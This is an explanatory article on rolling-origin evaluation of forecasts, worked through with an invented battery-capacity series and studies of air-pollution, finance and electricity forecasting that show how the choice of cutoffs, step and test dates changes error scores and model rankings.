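# Rolling-origin evaluation: testing forecasts from many training cutoffs

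## Cutoffs, horizons and quantities that wear down

Rolling-origin evaluation tests forecasts on past data. The tester picks a date, hides everything after it, has a forecasting method predict from what remains, and compares the predictions with what happened. Then the tester moves the date forward and repeats the process, usually many times. Researchers have used it to test forecasts of air travel, bond yields, shop sales and household electricity use, and engineers have used it to test forecasts of how long a battery will last.

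A close fit to old data proves little, because a flexible enough curve can pass through every past observation and still miss the next one. Makridakis (1990), in *Sliding Simulation*, started from the premise that a forecaster should choose a model for its accuracy on data that were not used to fit it. In many fields, researchers select these test data at random, but this doesn't work for data in time order. *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (2026), a comparison of methods on 38 houses, explains that if the test days are chosen at random, the model learns from days that come after the ones it has to predict.

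### The parts of a test

The cutoff is the last date whose data a forecast may use. Most of the forecasting literature calls it the forecast origin, hence "rolling origin". The horizon is the number of steps from the cutoff to the target date, which is the date of the value being forecast. A forecast for Wednesday that uses data up to Sunday has a cutoff of Sunday, a horizon of three days and a target date of Wednesday. Some authors use "horizon" for the whole period that a forecast covers. Their "30-day horizon" contains thirty daily forecasts, with horizons of 1 to 30 days as defined here.

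The training window is the stretch of data, ending at the cutoff, from which the method estimates its parameters. It can start at the beginning of the series or cover only the recent past.

A single split, or fixed-origin test, trains the model on data before one cutoff and scores it on data after. A rolling-origin test repeats this at successively later cutoffs. The electricity comparison used 48 cutoffs a week apart and, from each one, forecast each of the next 30 days for 38 houses, which gives 48 × 30 × 38 = 54,720 forecasts per method. With one cutoff, all the forecasts would have been made on the same Sunday, and there would have been only 1,140 per method.

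Each forecast yields an error. In the notation of Hyndman, in *Time series cross-validation*, the manual page for a widely used piece of forecasting software, the error at horizon *h* from cutoff *t* is

$$e_{t+h} = y_{t+h} - \hat{y}_{t+h|t}$$

where *y* is the value that occurred and *ŷ* is the forecast made with data up to *t*. A negative error means the forecast was too high. The mean absolute error drops the signs and takes the average over *n* forecasts:

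$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum |e_{t+h}|$$

Mean absolute error has the same units as the series, so a value of 3 for a battery's capacity in percent means the forecasts missed by 3 percentage points on average.

Whether 3 points is good depends on how hard the series is to forecast, so the tester needs a crude forecast for comparison. The usual choice is the persistence forecast, also called the naïve forecast, which assumes that the last observed value will continue unchanged, so *ŷ* equals the value at the cutoff for every horizon. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) point out in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* that no method can do better on a random walk, a series whose every step is a fresh random draw around zero. Any method that seems to beat persistence on such a series has been lucky. Real series can come close to being random walks. In *Yield Curve Forecasting using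 Machine Learning and Econometrics*, Singh, Ogunfunmi and Das (2026) tested a long list of methods on 47 years of daily US Treasury yields. Persistence and ARIMA, a standard statistical model, did better overall than the deep learning methods, in all but one block of years.

### What is different about wear

A battery's capacity, the charge it can deliver when full, mostly falls over time, whereas a bond yield can rise or fall on any given day. *Optimal Signal Decomposition-based Multi-Stage Learning for Battery Health Estimation* (2025) plots the capacity of four cells that NASA ran to the end of their lives. Their capacity generally falls, but not at every cycle (one charge and discharge). Engineers call the brief recoveries capacity regeneration.

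Because battery capacity declines over time, a persistence forecast, which assumes no change, will nearly always be too high. A method can beat it merely by predicting some decline. The future values also lie outside the range of the past ones. Hewamalage and colleagues show that machine-learning models that work on the raw values of a steadily rising series have very little ability to predict beyond the range of their training data. A falling series poses the same problem. If a model has been trained on only one battery, and only down to 90% of its original capacity, then 85% is outside its training range.

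The rate of decline can change too. Attia, Bills and colleagues (2022), in *"Knees" in lithium-ion battery aging trajectories*, sort the fade of lithium-ion cells into three shapes: linear, slowing and accelerating. Fade often slows because a film that grows on the electrode hinders its own further growth. When fade accelerates, sometimes abruptly, the bend in the curve is called a "knee". Two of the four test cells in *Incremental Multistep Forecasting of Battery Degradation Using Pseudo Targets* (2025) had a knee, and the four cells' lifetimes ranged from 168 to 1,887 cycles.

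Battery researchers have no agreed numerical definition of the knee, though it is easy to see on a finished plot. The mathematically correct definition is the point of greatest curvature, but finding it requires a second derivative, which is nearly impossible to estimate well from noisy readings. Attia and colleagues tried five workarounds on one cell and got fairly close results, with the knee falling between cycle 365 and cycle 391. Most such methods need the whole curve, however, including the part after the bend, which a forecaster doesn't have at a cutoff before the knee. *A Transferable Physics-Informed Framework for Battery Degradation Diagnosis* (2025) distinguishes the knee from the knee-onset, the earlier point at which a straight line stops describing the fade well.

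So the difficulty of the forecasting task depends on the point in the battery's life at which the forecast starts. In *Long-horizon Forecasting of Sodium-ion Battery Charge-profile Evolution and Degradation* (2026), neural networks could forecast as many as 600 cycles ahead before their forecasts became unstable, but only from certain starting points along the ageing path. To compare the models fairly, the researchers had to cap the test at roughly the length of the shortest stable run.

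A battery's owner usually wants to know when it will be too weak for its job, rather than its capacity at cycle 700. End of life is the time at which the quantity crosses a failure threshold, and remaining useful life is the time from a given cutoff to that crossing. The threshold is a convention. *Challenges and Opportunities for Second-life Batteries* (2023), a review, uses 80% of nominal capacity, while the NASA tests ran until capacity was 30% below its rated value. The error in a predicted crossing date is measured in time rather than percent, and it needs its own scoring. Attia and colleagues note that two cells with the same capacity today may have entirely different remaining lives, so current capacity alone is not enough to predict the date.

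### An invented battery

The running example is an invented battery. A technician measures its capacity every 100 cycles as a percentage of its capacity when new, and the failure threshold is 80%.

| Cycles | 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | 600 | 700 | 800 | 900 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity (%) | 100 | 99 | 98 | 97 | 96 | 95 | 93 | 90 | 86 | 81 | 75 |
| Loss since last reading | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

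The battery loses one point per reading for the first 500 cycles, and after that each loss is one point larger than the one before. Unlike readings from a real cell, these have no noise or recoveries, so the arithmetic is easy to follow by hand.

Capacity stands at 81 after 900 cycles and at 75 after 1,000, so it crosses 80 somewhere between. If it falls evenly over that interval, the crossing comes one sixth of the way along:

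$$900 + 100 \times \frac{81-80}{81-75} \approx 917 \text{ cycles}$$

At a cutoff of 500 cycles the remaining useful life is therefore about 417 cycles, though nobody at that cutoff could know it.

The knee-onset is at 500 cycles, where the straight line ends. The knee itself is less obvious, even in this example. The closest these readings come to a second derivative is the change in the loss from one interval to the next. That change is the same at 500, 600, 700, 800 and 900 cycles, so it doesn't identify a single point. One of the workarounds that Attia and colleagues tried, the "Kneedle" method, draws a line from the beginning of life to the end of life and finds the reading farthest from it. Here that is the reading at 600 cycles, about 6.1 points above the line, compared with 5.9 at 500 and 5.3 at 700.

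### The record of a test

A rolling-origin test produces a table with one row per cutoff and one column per horizon. The table below shows the persistence forecast's errors on the invented battery for cutoffs from 300 to 900 cycles. One step is 100 cycles, and each error is the actual value minus the forecast, in percentage points.

| Cutoff (cycles) | Forecast (%) | 1 step ahead | 2 steps ahead | 3 steps ahead |
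|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 97 | −1 | −2 | −4 |
| 400 | 96 | −1 | −3 | −6 |
| 500 | 95 | −2 | −5 | −9 |
| 600 | 93 | −3 | −7 | −12 |
| 700 | 90 | −4 | −9 | −15 |
| 800 | 86 | −5 | −11 | |
| 900 | 81 | −6 | | |
| Mean absolute error | | 3.1 | 6.2 | 9.2 |

For the row for 600, the tester uses the reading at that cutoff, 93, as the forecast for 700, 800 and 900 cycles. The actual readings were 90, 86 and 81, so the errors are −3, −7 and −12. Every entry in the table is negative, as expected when a no-change forecast is used for something that wears out. Errors for the same target lie on a diagonal, so those for 800 cycles are −9 in the row for 500, −7 in the row for 600 and −4 in the row for 700.

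The cells at the bottom right are blank because the data ran out. *Rolling Origin* (Svetunkov, 2025), a guide to another software package, describes two ways to handle this. The tester can stop at the last cutoff that has a full row, or continue with shorter rows to use every observation, which helps when the series is short. The choice affects the averages. The table above includes the shorter rows, so its columns average over seven, six and five cutoffs. If the tester had stopped at 700, the mean absolute errors would have been 2.2, 5.2 and 9.2, because the one-step and two-step columns would have lost the late cutoffs, where the battery was fading fastest.

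A method also needs some history before its first forecast, so the earliest points in a series can't serve as cutoffs. The model in *World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging* (2026) takes in 30 cycles and forecasts 80 cycles ahead, so every cell loses 110 cycles from the evaluation. The shortest-lived test cell lasted 169 cycles, which left 59 points to score.

### Where the method came from, and its many names

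Hewamalage and colleagues credit Armstrong and Grohman (1972), in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Long-Range Market Forecasting*, with one of the first clear descriptions of the procedure. Armstrong and Grohman compared three approaches to forecasting air travel in the United States. They took 1962 as the base year and forecast each year from 1963 to 1968. Then they added the actual figure for 1963 and forecast 1964 to 1968, and so on until the cutoff was 1967 and they forecast only 1968. This gave 21 forecasts per approach, including six one year ahead but only one six years ahead.

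An econometric model, which predicted travel from prices, incomes and other causes, had an average error of 5.8%. The error was 19.3% for extrapolation of the past growth rate and 28.1% for the expert judgment of the Federal Aviation Administration. The econometric model's advantage over the experts grew with the horizon, which a test of only one-year forecasts could not have shown. Like any test on past data, this one covered events that had already happened when Armstrong and Grohman built their model, and they conceded in a footnote that these were not forecasts in the strictest sense.

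Tashman (2000), in a review of out-of-sample testing for the *International Journal of Forecasting*, set out the choices involved in such a test and complained that researchers had never analyzed them formally. For individual series, Tashman recommended using rolling origins, re-estimating the model's coefficients as the origin moves, and testing on more than one period.

By then the procedure had turned up in several fields under different names. Makridakis's term "sliding simulation" did not last, but "time series cross-validation" did. In a 2011 post on R-bloggers, Hyndman acknowledged that forecasters would normally speak of a "rolling origin", but he preferred "time series cross-validation" because the procedure is the natural counterpart of leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each observation from all the others. People now use "rolling origin" and "time series cross-validation"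 interchangeably, though Hewamalage and colleagues see a small difference in that the latter also allows the tester to skip cutoffs.

"Prequential" is short for "predictive sequential". The statistician Philip Dawid used the word in the subtitle of a 1984 paper, *Present Position and Potential Developments*, and it is now common among researchers who work with streaming data. Prequential testing originally concerned forecasts one step ahead. In a later tutorial, *Prequential Analysis*, Dawid explains how it differs from ordinary cross-validation. In cross-validation, the battery's reading at 600 cycles would help to predict the one at 700, and vice versa. A prequential test predicts each reading only from earlier ones.

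"Backtesting" comes from finance and is the broadest of these terms, covering any trial of a model or trading strategy on historical data, including a single split. "Walk-forward testing" also comes from trading. In its textbook form, the trader tunes a strategy on one stretch of data, tests it on the short stretch that follows, then moves both stretches forward by the length of the second, so the test periods never overlap. Rolling-origin test periods often overlap. Singh and colleagues forecast 15 business days at a time and moved the cutoff forward by 5, so most days received forecasts from three different cutoffs.

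"Rolling origin" and "rolling window" are the two terms most likely to be confused. A rolling origin means that the cutoff moves, while a rolling window means that the start of the training data moves with it, so the oldest observations drop out. When the battery's cutoff goes from 500 to 600 cycles, the origin has rolled whether the model now trains on all the readings from 0 to 600 or only on the last four. Tashman listed the two choices separately, and Hyndman's software always moves the origin but uses a rolling window only on request. Published papers use the terms more loosely. *The cost of ensembling* (2025), a study of retail forecasts, has a section titled "Rolling window evaluation" that describes a rolling origin with a training window that may either grow or stay the same size. Readers who see "rolling" in a methods section therefore have to check whether the start of the training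 data moves along with the cutoff.

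## What a single cutoff hides

Testing from a single cutoff is easiest, but Tashman had two objections to it, which Hewamalage and colleagues restate for machine-learning researchers. With one series, it yields only one forecast at each horizon, and the errors may reflect whatever the series happened to be doing just after the cutoff. The tester also has to choose the cutoff, often arbitrarily.

### One error at each horizon

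Suppose the tester forecasts the invented battery's capacity with a straight line, fitted by least squares to all the readings up to the cutoff. With a cutoff at 300 cycles, the four readings lie exactly on a line that falls one point per 100 cycles, and the tester extends that line to the end of the data.

| Target (cycles) | 400 | 500 | 600 | 700 | 800 | 900 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
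| Horizon (steps) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Forecast (%) | 96 | 95 | 94 | 93 | 92 | 91 | 90 |
| Actual (%) | 96 | 95 | 93 | 90 | 86 | 81 | 75 |
| Error (points) | 0 | 0 | −1 | −3 | −6 | −10 | −15 |

The mean absolute error is 5 points, but that average mixes a perfect forecast 100 cycles ahead with a very bad one 700 cycles ahead. With only one error at each horizon, the tester can't know whether the perfect forecast two steps ahead was typical or lucky. The errors grow from left to right as the horizon gets longer, but the battery also gets older, and a single split can't separate the two effects.

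A longer test period doesn't help much. For a single series it means forecasting further ahead, and Hewamalage and colleagues warn that this mixes very different tasks. The latest ups and downs of a series may matter most when forecasting one step ahead, but they may be irrelevant at 400 steps, where trend and seasonality matter most. A method that forecasts well one step ahead may therefore do poorly at 400, and vice versa.

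### The same horizon from six cutoffs

To separate the two effects, the tester can keep the horizon at 200 cycles and move the cutoff. At each cutoff the tester fits the line again to all the readings so far. At 600 cycles, for example, the seven readings average 96.86% at an average age of 300 cycles, and the fitted line falls by 1.107 points per 100 cycles. The target, 800 cycles, is 500 cycles beyond that average age, so the forecast is

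$$96.86 - 5 \times 1.107 \approx 91.3$$

The battery actually had 86% left, so the forecast was 5.3 points too high.

The table below also gives the persistence forecast's error and the line's skill. Skill is one minus the ratio of a method's absolute error to that of the persistence forecast. A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, a forecast as accurate as persistence has a skill of 0, and a worse one has a negative skill.

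| Cutoff (cycles) | Line's forecast (%) | Actual (%) | Line's error | Persistence error | Skill of the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 95.0 | 95 | 0 | −2 | 1.00 |
| 400 | 94.0 | 93 | −1.0 | −3 | 0.67 |
| 500 | 93.0 | 90 | −3.0 | −5 | 0.40 |
| 600 | 91.3 | 86 | −5.3 | −7 | 0.24 |
| 700 | 88.8 | 81 | −7.8 | −9 | 0.13 |
| 800 | 85.4 | 75 | −10.4 | −11 | 0.06 |

The method and horizon are the same in every row, but the result depends on the cutoff. A tester who used only the cutoff at 300 cycles would call the straight line perfect, while one who used only the cutoff at 800 would find it barely better than assuming no change. Extended from 800 cycles, the line puts the battery at 85.4% after 1,000 cycles, above the failure threshold of 80%, but the battery had already failed by then.

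The choice of cutoff can also determine which of two methods is more accurate. A crude rule of thumb, for example, is that the battery will lose 4 points over the next 200 cycles, whatever its age. The rule's absolute errors from the six cutoffs are 2, 1, 1, 3, 5 and 7 points. The line is more accurate at 300 cycles, the two tie at 400, and the rule is more accurate at every later cutoff. Over all six cutoffs, the rule's mean absolute error is 3.2 points, against 4.6 for the line.

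Sales forecasters have a similar problem with the calendar. Hewamalage and colleagues note that errors measured in one part of the year may be a poor guide to errors at Christmas or in the holiday season. *The cost of ensembling* used a test period of one complete year so that swings within the year would not sway the result. *On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting* (2025) argues more broadly for moving the cutoff, because the model is then tested on different seasons, trends and shifts in level. Unlike Christmas, a battery's knee comes only once, so testing a short-range forecast of fast fade requires a cutoff late in the battery's life.

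A single cutoff can also distort the benchmark. With a fixed cutoff, the persistence forecast gets more out of date at every step, but with a moving cutoff, it restarts from the latest value each time. Hewamalage and colleagues show the difference on a monthly series with a yearly pattern, using root mean square error, which gives large misses extra weight. Persistence had an error of 37.1 with a fixed cutoff and 31.2 with a moving one. A standard smoothing model had an error of 29.9, which works out to a skill of 0.19 against the fixed-cutoff persistence forecast but only 0.04 against the moving-cutoff one. A skill score is therefore fair only if the model and the persistence forecast start from the same cutoffs.

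### Choosing the date

The best evidence that the choice of date matters comes from finance, where researchers commonly refit a model as each new observation arrives and forecast the next one, instead of using a single split. They still have to choose when to start scoring the forecasts. Hansen and Timmermann (2012), in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, found no broadly accepted guidelines for that choice. Some researchers train on the first 20 years of data and score the rest, while others reserve the last 10 or 20 years for scoring. One textbook advises picking a date near the end of the data.

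Hansen and Timmermann calculated what happens when a researcher tries many starting dates and reports the most favorable. They considered a model with one additional predictor that is worthless, and a statistical test that should wrongly find an improvement 5% of the time. If the researcher tries every starting date between 10% and 90% of the way through the data, the test wrongly finds an improvement at one or more of them about 15% of the time. Trying only the dates between 80% and 90% raises the rate above 10%. False findings are most likely when the scoring period is short, which counts against the textbook's advice. The same problem can arise without cheating when many researchers study the same data and each tries a different date.

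Kolev and Karapandza (2017), in *Out-of-sample equity premium predictability and sample split–invariant inference*, tested whether 21 variables predict the equity premium, the return on US shares above the risk-free rate. They repeated each test with scoring starting at every possible date that left at least 5% of the data on either side. For some variables, returns appeared predictable with certain starting dates but not with others. Traditional predictors did well from many starting dates but not all, while measures of investor sentiment hardly ever did well. Kolev and Karapandza conclude that a researcher could support or refute predictability just by moving the date, and they recommend plotting the results for every possible date.

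The results of these tests depended on where the scoring began, even though each test averaged over many cutoffs. A single split uses only one cutoff, so it is even more vulnerable to an unlucky date.

### A reversed ranking at one Spanish station

García Crespi, Yubero Funes and Alfosea Simón (2026) compared a single split with a rolling-origin test in *Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting*. They forecast PM10, airborne particles up to 10 micrometers across, one to seven days ahead at a monitoring station in Elche, in southeastern Spain. Their machine-learning model was XGBoost, which adds together many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Their statistical model was SARIMA, a version of ARIMA that allows for a repeating seasonal pattern, here a weekly one.

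In the single split, they trained XGBoost on data from 2017 to 2022 and scored it on 325 days of 2023. Its skill was between 0.23 and 0.30 at all seven horizons, so it looked useful for the whole week ahead.

The rolling-origin test covered 2020 to 2023 in 47 monthly folds. Each fold consists of one cutoff and the test data that follow it. XGBoost was trained on an expanding window. One day ahead, its average skill was −0.19, and it did no better than persistence in 34 of the 47 folds. Its skill was close to zero from two to four days ahead and between 0.07 and 0.14 from five to seven. SARIMA beat XGBoost at every horizon, and its average skill was always positive, from 0.03 at one day ahead to 0.20 at six.

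García Crespi and colleagues call this a reversal of the model ranking, but their results support only part of that claim. They tested XGBoost on both the single split and the rolling-origin test, but SARIMA only on the rolling-origin test. SARIMA might have beaten XGBoost on the single split too, in which case the order of the two models did not change. XGBoost's standing against persistence did change, most clearly one day ahead.

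The two tests also scored different periods. The single split used only 2023, while about three quarters of the rolling-origin test fell in earlier years, which may have been harder to forecast. The early folds also had less training data, since the first training window covered only 2017 to 2019 and about half of the station's 2017 record was missing. Any of these differences could have lowered XGBoost's average even if the single split was not flawed. Scoring both versions of XGBoost on the same days of 2023 would have been a cleaner comparison. The study shows that one good year was a poor guide to the average over four, which is Tashman's point about phases, but it doesn't show how much of the drop came from the change of method.

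### Fitting once or refitting every month

Monahan and da Silva (2026), in *Quantifying Protocol-Induced Uncertainty in Comparative Predictive-Model Evaluation*, followed up the Elche result by asking whether rankings change in the same way elsewhere. They used daily PM10 readings from 425 background stations in Europe, sited away from traffic and industry, and 365 monitors in the United States. The models were again persistence, SARIMA and XGBoost, forecasting one to seven days ahead.

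Both their tests scored forecasts made at the start of each month during the last two years of a station's record. In what they call the static split, they fitted each model once, on the first 75% of the data before those two years. In the rolling-origin test, they refitted each model every month. They then ranked the three models at each horizon under both tests and measured how much the rankings differed.

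The measure uses Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings pair by pair. It is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Monahan and da Silva subtract τ from 1 and average over the seven horizons to get what they call the Protocol Sensitivity Score:

$$\text{PSS} = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{h=1}^{7}\left(1-\tau_h\right)$$

The score is twice the share of model pairs that change places, so identical rankings score 0 and fully reversed ones score 2. Two unrelated rankings would score 1 on average. Three models make three pairs, so if one pair changes places at some horizon, τ is (2 − 1)/3 = 1/3 and that horizon contributes 1 − 1/3 = 2/3.

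The average score between the two tests was 0.801 in Europe, which means 40% of the pairs changed places. It was above zero at 420 of the 425 stations and at least 1 at 116 of them. In the United States the average was 0.772. Monahan and da Silva also found that the best model changed on at least four of the seven horizons at 35.3% of stations in Europe, with an uncertainty range of 22% to 48%, and at 31.5% in the United States. The rankings differed most for forecasts one day ahead, where the best model differed between the two tests in 47.3% of cases.

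Any small change to a test may reorder models that are nearly tied, so Monahan and da Silva made small changes within each test for comparison and refitted everything. Moving the end of the training data by one or three months in the static split gave an average score of 0.072. Moving the monthly refitting dates by 15 days in the rolling-origin test, while scoring exactly the same forecasts, gave 0.230. Switching from one test to the other had 11 times the effect of the first change and 3.5 times the effect of the second. The effect of the 15-day shift is still not negligible, and few studies report which day of the month they refit on.

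They then repeated the work with nine models, adding six statistical and machine-learning methods. The winner now changed at 60.2% of European stations and 67.4% of American ones. The average score in Europe still fell, to 0.540, because many of the 36 pairs of models were easy to order. Persistence stayed near the bottom and the flexible methods near the top, where the models performed similarly. The table gives the European results for both sets of models.

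| Change to the test | Score, 3 models | Winner changed, 3 models | Score, 9 models | Winner changed, 9 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From fitting once to refitting monthly | 0.801 | 35.3% | 0.540 | 60.2% |
| Training end moved by 1 or 3 months | 0.072 | 0.8% | 0.157 | 27.2% |
| Refitting dates moved by 15 days | 0.230 | 4.9% | 0.251 | 22.8% |

As a further check, they fixed the whole procedure in advance and ran it once on European stations they had set aside. The winner changed at 20.3% of 271 other background stations and at 23.1% of 520 stations near traffic or industry. The effect appeared again, but both rates were lower than the 35.3% from the main set.

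The two tests in this study differ in how often the tester fits the model, a choice that affects any rolling-origin test. Both use forecasts from the same monthly cutoffs, about 24 per station, scored on the same days, so the study does not strictly compare one cutoff with many.

The age of the training data at the start of scoring explains little of the gap. At the typical European station, the static split's training data ended 637 days before scoring began. When Monahan and da Silva reran the static split with training data right up to the start of the scoring period, the score between the two tests hardly changed, from 0.801 to 0.773. They did not establish why repeated refitting changes the rankings, and they tried but failed to predict from a station's data how sensitive its ranking would be.

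They ran the Elche station through the same procedure, and it ranked among the most stable tenth, with a score of 0.286 and no change of winner at any of the seven horizons. When they tried to reproduce the original rolling-origin result with the European Environment Agency's record for the station, which has readings for 84.3% of days, XGBoost's skill one day ahead was +0.13 instead of −0.19. A stricter quality filter, closer to the one in the original study, lowered it to −0.15, but SARIMA still did not dominate as it had before. XGBoost's poor showing seems to have depended heavily on how gaps in the data were handled. Across 30 versions of the refitting calendar, the day of refitting accounted for 88.5% of the variation in XGBoost's one-day skill, and none of the one-day differences between models was statistically significant.

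### Changing the scored days

In Monahan and da Silva's study, the result most relevant to arbitrary test dates comes from a flawed control. When they first moved the refitting dates, they let the scored days move too, and the average score was 0.721, almost as high as the 0.801 they had found between the two tests. When they repeated the control on identical scored days, the average fell to 0.230.

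The models, stations and rolling-origin procedure were the same both times. In the first attempt, switching to other days alone changed the order of 36% of the pairs. The effect was stronger with nine models. The winner changed at 85.9% of stations when only 0.5% of the scored forecasts matched, compared with 22.8% when all of them matched and 60.2% between the two main tests. Monahan and da Silva treated this as a flaw to remove because they wanted to isolate the effect of the refitting calendar, but it also means that, for someone choosing a test period, the choice of days can matter about as much as the choice of test.

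About 24 forecasts per horizon is a small sample for daily air pollution, and these models were often nearly tied. The ranking changed less at stations where the models differed clearly. Rankings from tests with more cutoffs should be steadier, though this was not tried in the study.

Air pollution also differs from battery wear because it doesn't build up steadily. PM10 rises and falls with the weather, traffic and the season, and in Elche also with dust from the Sahara, so a forecast that does badly on one set of days may do better on another. For a battery, moving the test dates also changes the battery's age, and the errors change in a consistent direction, as the straight line's did. The percentages from the air-quality study therefore can't be applied to batteries. The invented battery suggests that the choice of date could matter even more for batteries, but one made-up series can't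 show by how much.

### Where a single split is good enough

A single split takes much less computation because it needs only one fit per model, whereas monthly refitting over two years needs about 24. For a large neural network, the single split can take an afternoon and the monthly refits several weeks. A single split is also a sensible first check, since a model that does badly on it may not be worth a longer test.

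A single cutoff also suits forecasting competitions. The organizers can publish each series up to the cutoff and hide the rest until everyone has submitted, so no entrant can train on the answers. With a moving cutoff, they would have to release some answers after each round. Hewamalage and colleagues think a single cutoff may be enough in large competitions such as M3 and M4, because the series cover different calendar dates and their unusual periods needn't coincide. Tashman suggested that such competitions use clearly described groups of series, similar within each group and different between groups, so that readers can tell where the results apply.

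Using many series helps only if their cutoffs fall in different phases. Fifty batteries tested from a single cutoff at 300 cycles would give fifty errors at each horizon instead of one. But if they all aged like the invented battery, the straight-line forecast would be exactly right 200 cycles ahead for all fifty.

A single split is also less prone to leakage, the use of information that was not available at the cutoff. In a rolling-origin test, the test data for one cutoff become training data for later ones. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to separate the training code from the scoring code, and hard for an outsider to check that no forecast used data from after its cutoff. With a single split, the tester can keep the test data in a separate file and not open it until the forecasts are finished.

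## Choosing where the cutoffs fall

A tester has to choose where the cutoff starts, how far it moves each time and where it stops. Tashman warned that studies that leave these choices unexamined are hard to replicate and compare. It helps to make the choices before seeing any forecast errors, and in the order below, because each one limits the next.

1. Set the longest horizon, *H*, from the decision that the forecast serves. If a replacement battery takes 200 cycles to arrive, the owner needs forecasts 200 cycles ahead, which is two steps in the invented series.
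2. Set *n*₀, the number of observations in the first training window.
3. Set the step, *s*, which is the number of observations by which the cutoff moves each time.
4. Find the last usable cutoff. It lies *H* observations before the end of the data, so that even the longest forecast has an actual value to compare with.
5. Put the cutoff at observation *n*₀. Train on the data up to it, forecast 1 to *H* steps ahead, and record each error with its cutoff and horizon. Move the cutoff forward by *s* and repeat until it passes the last usable one.

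With *T* observations in all, the number of cutoffs is

$$K = \left\lfloor \frac{T - n_0 - H}{s} \right\rfloor + 1$$

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. The battery has 11 readings. With four in the first training window, a horizon of two steps and a step of one, *K* is (11 − 4 − 2)/1 + 1 = 6. These are the six cutoffs from 300 to 800 cycles used in the previous section. A worked example in tidymodels' *Modeling time series with tidy resampling*, a tutorial for a family of R packages, has 309 months of alcohol sales, a first window of 240 months and forecasts up to 12 months ahead. The formula gives 58 cutoffs, and so does the software.

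The decision a forecast supports can rule out short horizons as well as long ones. *Rob Hyndman on Time-Series Cross-Validation*, a blog post from the software company SAS, describes a business that can do nothing about supply or demand for the next two weeks. It needs the forecast for three weeks ahead, however good the one-week forecast is.

### The first and last cutoffs

An early first cutoff adds cutoffs to the test, but the model has little to learn from at those cutoffs. Suppose each battery reading carried a random measurement error with a standard deviation σ of 1 point. A straight line fitted to *n* readings and extended to age *x*₀ would inherit an error with a standard deviation of

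$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x_0-\bar{x})^2}{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})^2}}$$

where *x̄* is the average age of the readings. For a forecast two steps ahead, this comes to 3.6 points with two readings, 1.6 with four and 0.8 with nine. The young battery loses only 2 points in that time, so a line through two readings would mostly forecast noise.

*Wind Speed Forecasting Using a Spatio-Temporal Hybrid Model* (2026), a study of South African wind stations, has five cutoffs in 1,818 days. The first cutoff comes after 100 days, but the researchers set aside a fifth of the data for calibration, so the first model trained on 80 days. The second trained on 422. The average over the cutoffs therefore combines results from a model trained on less than a year of data with results from models trained on more. *Finite Sample Weighting of Recursive Forecast Errors* (Brooks, Burke and Stanescu, 2015) proposes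 weighting the errors, which would let a tester keep early cutoffs without counting them in full.

A later first cutoff leaves less data for scoring. In *Greykite*, a paper on LinkedIn's open-source forecasting library, Hosseini, Chen and colleagues (2022) recommend at least two years of training data for daily series, so that the model can learn the yearly pattern, and test periods that cover at least another year. Together these require at least three years of data, but one of their own daily series, on road traffic around San Francisco, lasts only two. They kept the full year of tests, so the first model had about one year of training data.

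A long horizon removes the latest cutoffs. If the battery's owner wanted forecasts 500 cycles ahead, *H* would be 5 and only three cutoffs would remain, at 300, 400 and 500 cycles. All three come before the fade speeds up. A smaller step wouldn't add later cutoffs, because no cutoff after 500 has an actual value 500 cycles later. The tester would need a longer record or more batteries.

### How far to move each time

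Moving the cutoff forward one observation at a time gives the most cutoffs. Hosseini and colleagues recommend this in general, and *On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting* does it for that reason. The main drawback is the amount of computation, especially if the tester refits a slow model at every cutoff. For hourly data, Hosseini and colleagues moved the cutoff four hours at a time, which still gave 2,190 cutoffs in a year.

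Each extra cutoff adds less information than an independent test would, because neighboring forecasts share most of their training data and many of their targets. Velichko and Mahmoud (2026), in *Asymmetric Bidirectional Predictive Dynamics in Google Search and COVID-19 Time Series*, repeated their whole analysis in 400-day windows that moved one day at a time, so neighboring windows had 399 days in common. They therefore used the share of windows with a positive result to measure how long an effect persisted, and did not count the windows as independent replications. Even a weekly step can leave a lot of overlap. *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* reports 54,720 forecasts per method, but these cover 359 days in 38 houses, or 13,642 daily readings, so each reading was scored about four times on average. Significance tests also need to account for overlapping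 errors.

Still, a small step makes the test less likely to miss a sudden change. In the electricity study, the scaled error for the first week of the forecast was 0.49 at the cutoff of November 24, 2024 and 1.17 a week later, when the heating season began abruptly. The scaled error is the forecast's error divided by the average error, in the earlier data, of assuming that each day repeats the same weekday of the week before. With a two-week step, the test would have included only one of those two cutoffs, so the result would have depended on which one.

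A step can also line up with a cycle in the data. All 48 cutoffs in the electricity study were Sundays, so every forecast one day ahead was for a Monday and every forecast five days ahead was for a Friday. Friday is the main day of the weekend in Erbil, where the houses are, and consumption is harder to predict then, so the error peaked at horizons of 5, 12, 19 and 26 days. Someone who didn't know that every cutoff was a Sunday might conclude that forecasting five days ahead is harder than forecasting six. Chronos-2 was the most accurate model one day ahead, but the study tested this only for Mondays.

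If a utility issues its forecasts every Sunday, a weekly step is right. Otherwise, a step of eight days would easily keep the cutoffs from all falling on the same weekday. Each cutoff would fall one weekday later than the one before, and the same period would hold 42 cutoffs, six on each day of the week.

The same can happen with the seasons. The tidymodels tutorial also shows how to move the alcohol-sales cutoff a year at a time, which leaves six cutoffs instead of 58. All six fall at the end of December, so the one-month-ahead forecast is always for January. The wind study's cutoffs were 427 days apart, or about 14 months, so each came about two months later in the year than the last. That spreads them over the seasons, but only ten days are scored at each cutoff, for a total of 50.

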